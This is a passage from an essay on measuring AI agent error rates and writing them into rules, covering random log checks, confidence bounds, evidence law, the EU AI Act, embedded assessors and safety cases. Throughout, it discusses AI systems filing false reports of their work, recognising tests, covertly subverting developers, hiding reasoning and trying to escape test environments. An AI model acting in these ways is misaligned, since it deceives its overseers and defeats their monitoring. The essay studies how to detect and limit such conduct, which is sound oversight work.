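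Measurement can still work well for reports about finished work. A company can let an agent do its real jobs, then choose reports at random to check against the log. The agent has no test to recognise while it works, because nobody has yet decided which jobs to check. If 3,000 reports chosen this way all prove true, the upper bound on the rate of false reports for that period is 0.1%, and the tester needn't discard any of them. Replaying real conversations before release is similar, and OpenAI says it makes models less likely to recognise a test.

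Random checks work less well for rare and serious acts, because the harm comes before the check and a system that tries to defeat oversight may leave no evidence. For these acts, it is better to follow the causal view and find out why the model behaves well in tests and whether the same cause will operate in use. METR thinks outside testers can't do this by running a model before its release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

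## How error rates are written into rules

A rule that lets people rely on a report without checking it needs a minimum accuracy. If p is the probability that a report is correct, skipping the check saves money on average when

(1 − p) × loss from a false report < cost of a check.

Suppose an agent reports whether each invoice a company receives matches its order. The company loses $5,000 if it pays a wrong invoice, and checking a report costs $50. The company should skip the check only if the probability that the report is wrong, 1 − p, is below 50 / 5,000, so p must exceed 99%. If the loss were $500, p would have to exceed 90%, and if it were $50,000, p would have to exceed 99.9%.

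This assumes that a check always finds the mistake. A check that finds only 70% of mistakes is worth less, so the accuracy at which skipping it makes sense falls to about 98.6%, even though the reports are no safer. At an accuracy of 98.7%, relying on a report costs $65 on average and checking it costs $69.50, including the mistakes that the check misses. Checking is therefore not worth the money, but if a clerk could match the invoice without mistakes for $60, the company shouldn't use the agent for this job at all.

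The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that wrongly stopping Maria's disability payments costs the benefits office $200 in paperwork and Maria $5,000. An office that counted only its own loss would skip a $50 check at any accuracy above 75%. If it counted Maria's loss too, it would need accuracy of just over 99% to skip the check. Lawmakers therefore have a good reason to set the threshold, or at least specify which losses it includes, when the people who rely on a report are not the people it can hurt.

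### Why the rule should use a lower bound

An agent's true accuracy can only be estimated, so a rule has to specify which estimate counts. Suppose the rule accepted any agent that scored above 99% in its vendor's test. To pass a test of 50 reports, an agent would have to make no mistakes, and an agent whose reports are right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of doing that. If a vendor tested five versions of this quality, the chance that at least one would pass is about 90%.

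A better rule uses the lower confidence bound, the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the result. An agent needs to make 299 reports without a mistake to put its 95% lower bound above 99%. An agent that is 98% accurate would manage that only about once in 400 attempts.

The lower bound isn't the best guide for every decision. Suppose a company checks 400 reports itself and finds two false ones. It should expect an error rate of about 0.75%, by the same reasoning that gave an 11 in 12 chance of another success after ten out of ten, so skipping the $50 check would save money on average. But the lower bound on accuracy is only 98.4%, and a rule based on it would reject the agent. The argument for using the bound in a rule is that a vendor chooses the size of its test and benefits from a lucky result. Using the bound penalizes the vendor for running too small a test.

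Some good agents fail under this bound. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time would pass the 299-report test only 22% of the time. On a 2,000-report test that allows up to 12 mistakes, its chance of passing rises to about 79%.

### Fingerprints and known error rates

American courts have faced similar questions about expert witnesses. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess whether an expert's method is reliable before letting a jury hear the testimony. Judges may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards for using it, and whether scientists generally accept it.

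The Court set no maximum error rate. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party offering the expert to show that the method is more likely than not reliable. "More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be, so a method doesn't pass just by being right 51% of the time. The judge still has to decide how accurate a method must be to count as reliable.

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a stricter approach to methods such as fingerprint comparison. It wanted black-box studies. In these, examiners compare prints whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count mistakes without asking how the examiners reached their answers. PCAST relied on two such studies for fingerprints. The table covers comparisons in which the prints came from different people and the examiner reached a conclusion.

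| Study | False matches | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 6 of 3,628 | about 1 in 600 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, leaving out possible clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was valid but had a higher false-positive rate than jurors were likely to expect. It wanted courts to hear the upper bounds on that rate. A rule for AI agents should use the lower bound on accuracy for much the same reason.

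One of the two Miami-Dade rows leaves out 35 false matches that the researchers thought were clerical errors, though they couldn't be certain. PCAST objected to researchers excluding errors after they had seen the results. A clerical error can also send an innocent person to prison, so it belongs in the rate unless the laboratory's procedures would catch it. In the FBI study, a second examiner working independently would have caught all six false matches. A court therefore needs to know whether an error rate is for one examiner or for a laboratory where a second examiner repeats the work.

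Practitioners rejected much of the report. The FBI complained that PCAST had overlooked published studies that met PCAST's own criteria. The Justice Department later argued that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. The department was right, and this is another instance of the generality problem. But differences between laboratories are a reason to test each one, and they don't justify giving the jury no figure.

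### AI evidence without an expert

Rule 702 covers an expert who uses an AI system, but it doesn't clearly apply when a non-expert presents the system's output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No federal rule of evidence squarely prevents this testimony.

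A federal judiciary committee tried to close the gap with a new Rule 707. The latest draft, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), would make AI output meet the same requirements as an expert's opinion. The party offering the output would have to show that it helps the jury or judge, rests on sufficient data, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error".

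The draft falls between the reliabilist and causal views. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the system's method has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert can overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate. Under the committee's note, judges should also consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether the training data represented the relevant population, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had access to the system.

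The draft doesn't define "low", and no single figure would work for every use. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches one face in 10,000 and never misses a true match. The police compare a photograph with one suspect who, based on other evidence, has a 50% chance of being the culprit. A match raises that to 99.99%. If they instead search a database of a million people that includes the culprit, they should expect about 100 false matches along with the true one, so any given match has only about a 1% chance of being right. The program's error rate is the same in both cases, so a judge who asked only whether it was low would miss the difference.

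Lawyers disagreed about the rule from the beginning. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish an earlier draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. In its comments on that draft, the department said that existing rules covered the evidence and forecast "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Other lawyers warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes objections that the rule could catch routine evidence such as location data, and that the cost of technical experts would favour richer parties. That cost matters most to a criminal defendant, who might need an expert to introduce a program's output or to challenge it.

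In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the revised draft. *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In October, the committee heard from experts, who had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

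Ontario's proposal relies more on disclosure. The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes rules that would require parties to disclose which AI system produced their evidence, what prompts they used and how the system was trained. Judges would still decide whether the output was reliable. The other side could vary the prompts to see whether the answer changes. If ChatGPT names the defendant only when the prompt mentions his criminal record, the court learns that the answer depends on that record, which an average error rate would not show.

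### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to many systems that never produce evidence for a court, such as programs that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions for use to state that level and the measures behind it, but it sets no minimum. A vendor can also choose a measure that makes its product look good. The vendor of the stronger agent in the desktop tests could declare that 80.7% of the agent's success claims were correct, and users could not tell from this figure that such a claim was hardly evidence of success.

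Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. An organisation can provide for all of this while its overseers catch very few mistakes, so some researchers want oversight to be tested in experiments as well as checked against a list.

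Neither article sets a maximum error rate. But Article 14 does require, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as a camera that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. This requirement is easier to enforce than an error rate because an inspector can check the record for two names. But automation bias could still lead both people to accept the same wrong match, even if they check it separately.

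The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, then postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

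A standard could usefully specify how to measure accuracy even if it set no minimum. It could require agent vendors to publish true-positive and false-positive rates for each kind of job, with confidence bounds.

### Audits and embedded assessors

OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States that would be "capability-based", so a developer's duties would depend on what its model can do. Testing for a dangerous ability reverses the choice of confidence bound. If a model fails at 20 out of 20 attempts to break into a protected network, its real success rate could still be as high as 14%. A rule that imposed extra safeguards at 10% should use that upper bound, because otherwise a developer could avoid the safeguards by making few attempts.

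The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which it presented as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The terms of those agreements give some idea of what an AI audit can measure.

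One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, they will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI's monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

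An audit of the claim about internal use isn't informative without an estimate of the detection rate. Suppose the assessors search the records and find no attempts. If their method catches 90% of attempts, they can be 95% confident that there was at most one. At the same confidence level, there could have been up to four if it catches half, and up to 28 if it catches a tenth. These figures assume that the method misses each attempt independently. If it always misses one kind of attempt, there could have been any number of that kind. The assessors could estimate the detection rate by planting simulated attempts in the records, but they would have to guess what a real attempt looks like.

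The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These terms reasonably protect trade secrets, but readers may have to take some conclusions on trust. thezvi also objects that the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

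### Safety cases

The claims that Apollo will assess are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them. Unlike a threshold, which requires one number, a safety case can combine error rates with other kinds of evidence, such as the design of a backup system.

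In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

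Some of OpenAI's guidelines call for measurements. Developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set the rates that would block further training. They should also run live monitoring with high recall (a high true-positive rate) and an alert system that can pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Other guidelines set conditions that can't be expressed as error rates. Developers should keep agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and hide models' reasoning from the programs that grade them, so that training doesn't teach models to disguise their reasoning. The guidelines cover only training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

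The guidelines also hold named people responsible for the decision. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and a record of dissent. The blogger would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power to stop a run.

thezvi also argues that a model's attempt at serious misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This would change the measured rate a great deal. Suppose a model tries to escape its test environment 50 times, and the safeguards stop 49 of the attempts. A developer that counts only escapes records one incident. That may be the right number for estimating the harm so far, but the 50 attempts say more about the model, and about what would happen if someone removed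 the safeguards.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that one can fail without necessarily causing harm. Like checkers, layers can share weaknesses, since whatever defeats the containment may also disable the monitoring. A safety case therefore needs tests of the layers together, with an attacker trying to defeat both containment and monitoring.

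### When developers measure their own models

Developers still do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. They have good reason to, because they can test a model during training, when faults are easier to correct, and they have access to records that outsiders rarely see. But they choose the tasks, decide what counts as a failure and control which results they publish.

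A developer may also use its own models as judges. Anthropic, for example, publishes an index of how far Claude automates its AI research, and its own models make the ratings. Suppose a model rates 25% of projects as automated, but wrongly gives that rating to 10% of the projects that people led. If it never misses an automated project, the true share is about 17%. If a newer model also misses none but wrongly rates 15% of the projects that people led as automated, the published figure would rise to about 29% without any change in the work. Having people rate the same sample of projects each time would separate a change in the work from a change in the judge.

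An outsider can provide an independent check without repeating every test. A company could grade 2,000 of its agent's reports and let an outsider choose 100 of them at random to grade again. If the company had wrongly marked 5% of the reports as true, the outsider would have more than a 99% chance of drawing at least one of those. This takes little work and can uncover careless or biased grading. It wouldn't reveal that the company had chosen easy jobs, so the outsider should also choose the jobs, or at least draw them from a complete list.

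Outside assessors may still not be independent, because a company that selects and pays them can replace those who criticise it. Developers may soon help write the standards as well. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. Developers know most about how the tests work, but they also benefit from a threshold that their current models already meet. One remedy would be to let a regulator choose the assessor and set the threshold before anyone sees the results.

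### Thresholds, disclosure or argument

Fixed thresholds are easiest to enforce. A vendor knows in advance what it must show, and neither the vendor nor an inspector can change the requirement after seeing the result. But once a threshold is published, developers also know what to train for. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a test that becomes a target may measure familiarity with the test. They recommend generating new test scenarios and varying them. This makes it harder to train for the test, but also harder to keep the threshold equally demanding from year to year.

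To support a threshold, a test must also measure the error rate accurately, as well as rank models correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how a test will grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

Suppose one such model ignores warnings in 10% of tests and 4% of real cases, and another does so in 5% of tests and 2% of real cases. A rule that allowed at most 3% would reject both on their test results, although the second model meets it in use. If the models instead behaved better in tests than in use, the same rule could accept a model it should reject. A rule that required each new model to do better than the last would work in either case as long as the tests kept ranking the models correctly, but it wouldn't establish that any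 of them was safe enough.

Disclosure duties require developers to publish error rates without setting one limit for everybody. A shop whose mistakes cost $500 and a hospital whose mistakes cost $50,000 can use the same published rates and reach different decisions. This works well for buyers with the data and staff to do the arithmetic, but it does very little for Maria, who didn't choose the benefits office's agent and will never see its instructions for use. A developer can also meet the duty while its product remains bad, unless somebody has the power to act on what it discloses.

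Case-by-case argument is the most flexible approach because it can deal with a new system that has no record and give proper weight to a safeguard such as a backup that the agent can't reach. But the developer writes the argument, and reviewers may find it hard to notice what it leaves out. thezvi worries that listing known risks leaves a developer exposed to those that nobody thought to list. Decisions can also be inconsistent, as in courts, where two judges can hear the same evidence about a method and disagree about whether its error rate is low enough.

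The choice between these rules should depend mainly on what people can measure. A fixed threshold is practical for an agent's reports that it has read a file or run a test, because an inspector can check hundreds of them against a log. When an act is so rare and harmful that no test could show it happens seldom enough, the developer has to base its case on its safeguards. It should still commit to numbers for the parts it can test. Before a training run, for example, it could state that its monitor must catch at least 95% of simulated escape attempts, with a lower bound of 90%, and name the person who will stop the run if the monitor falls short.
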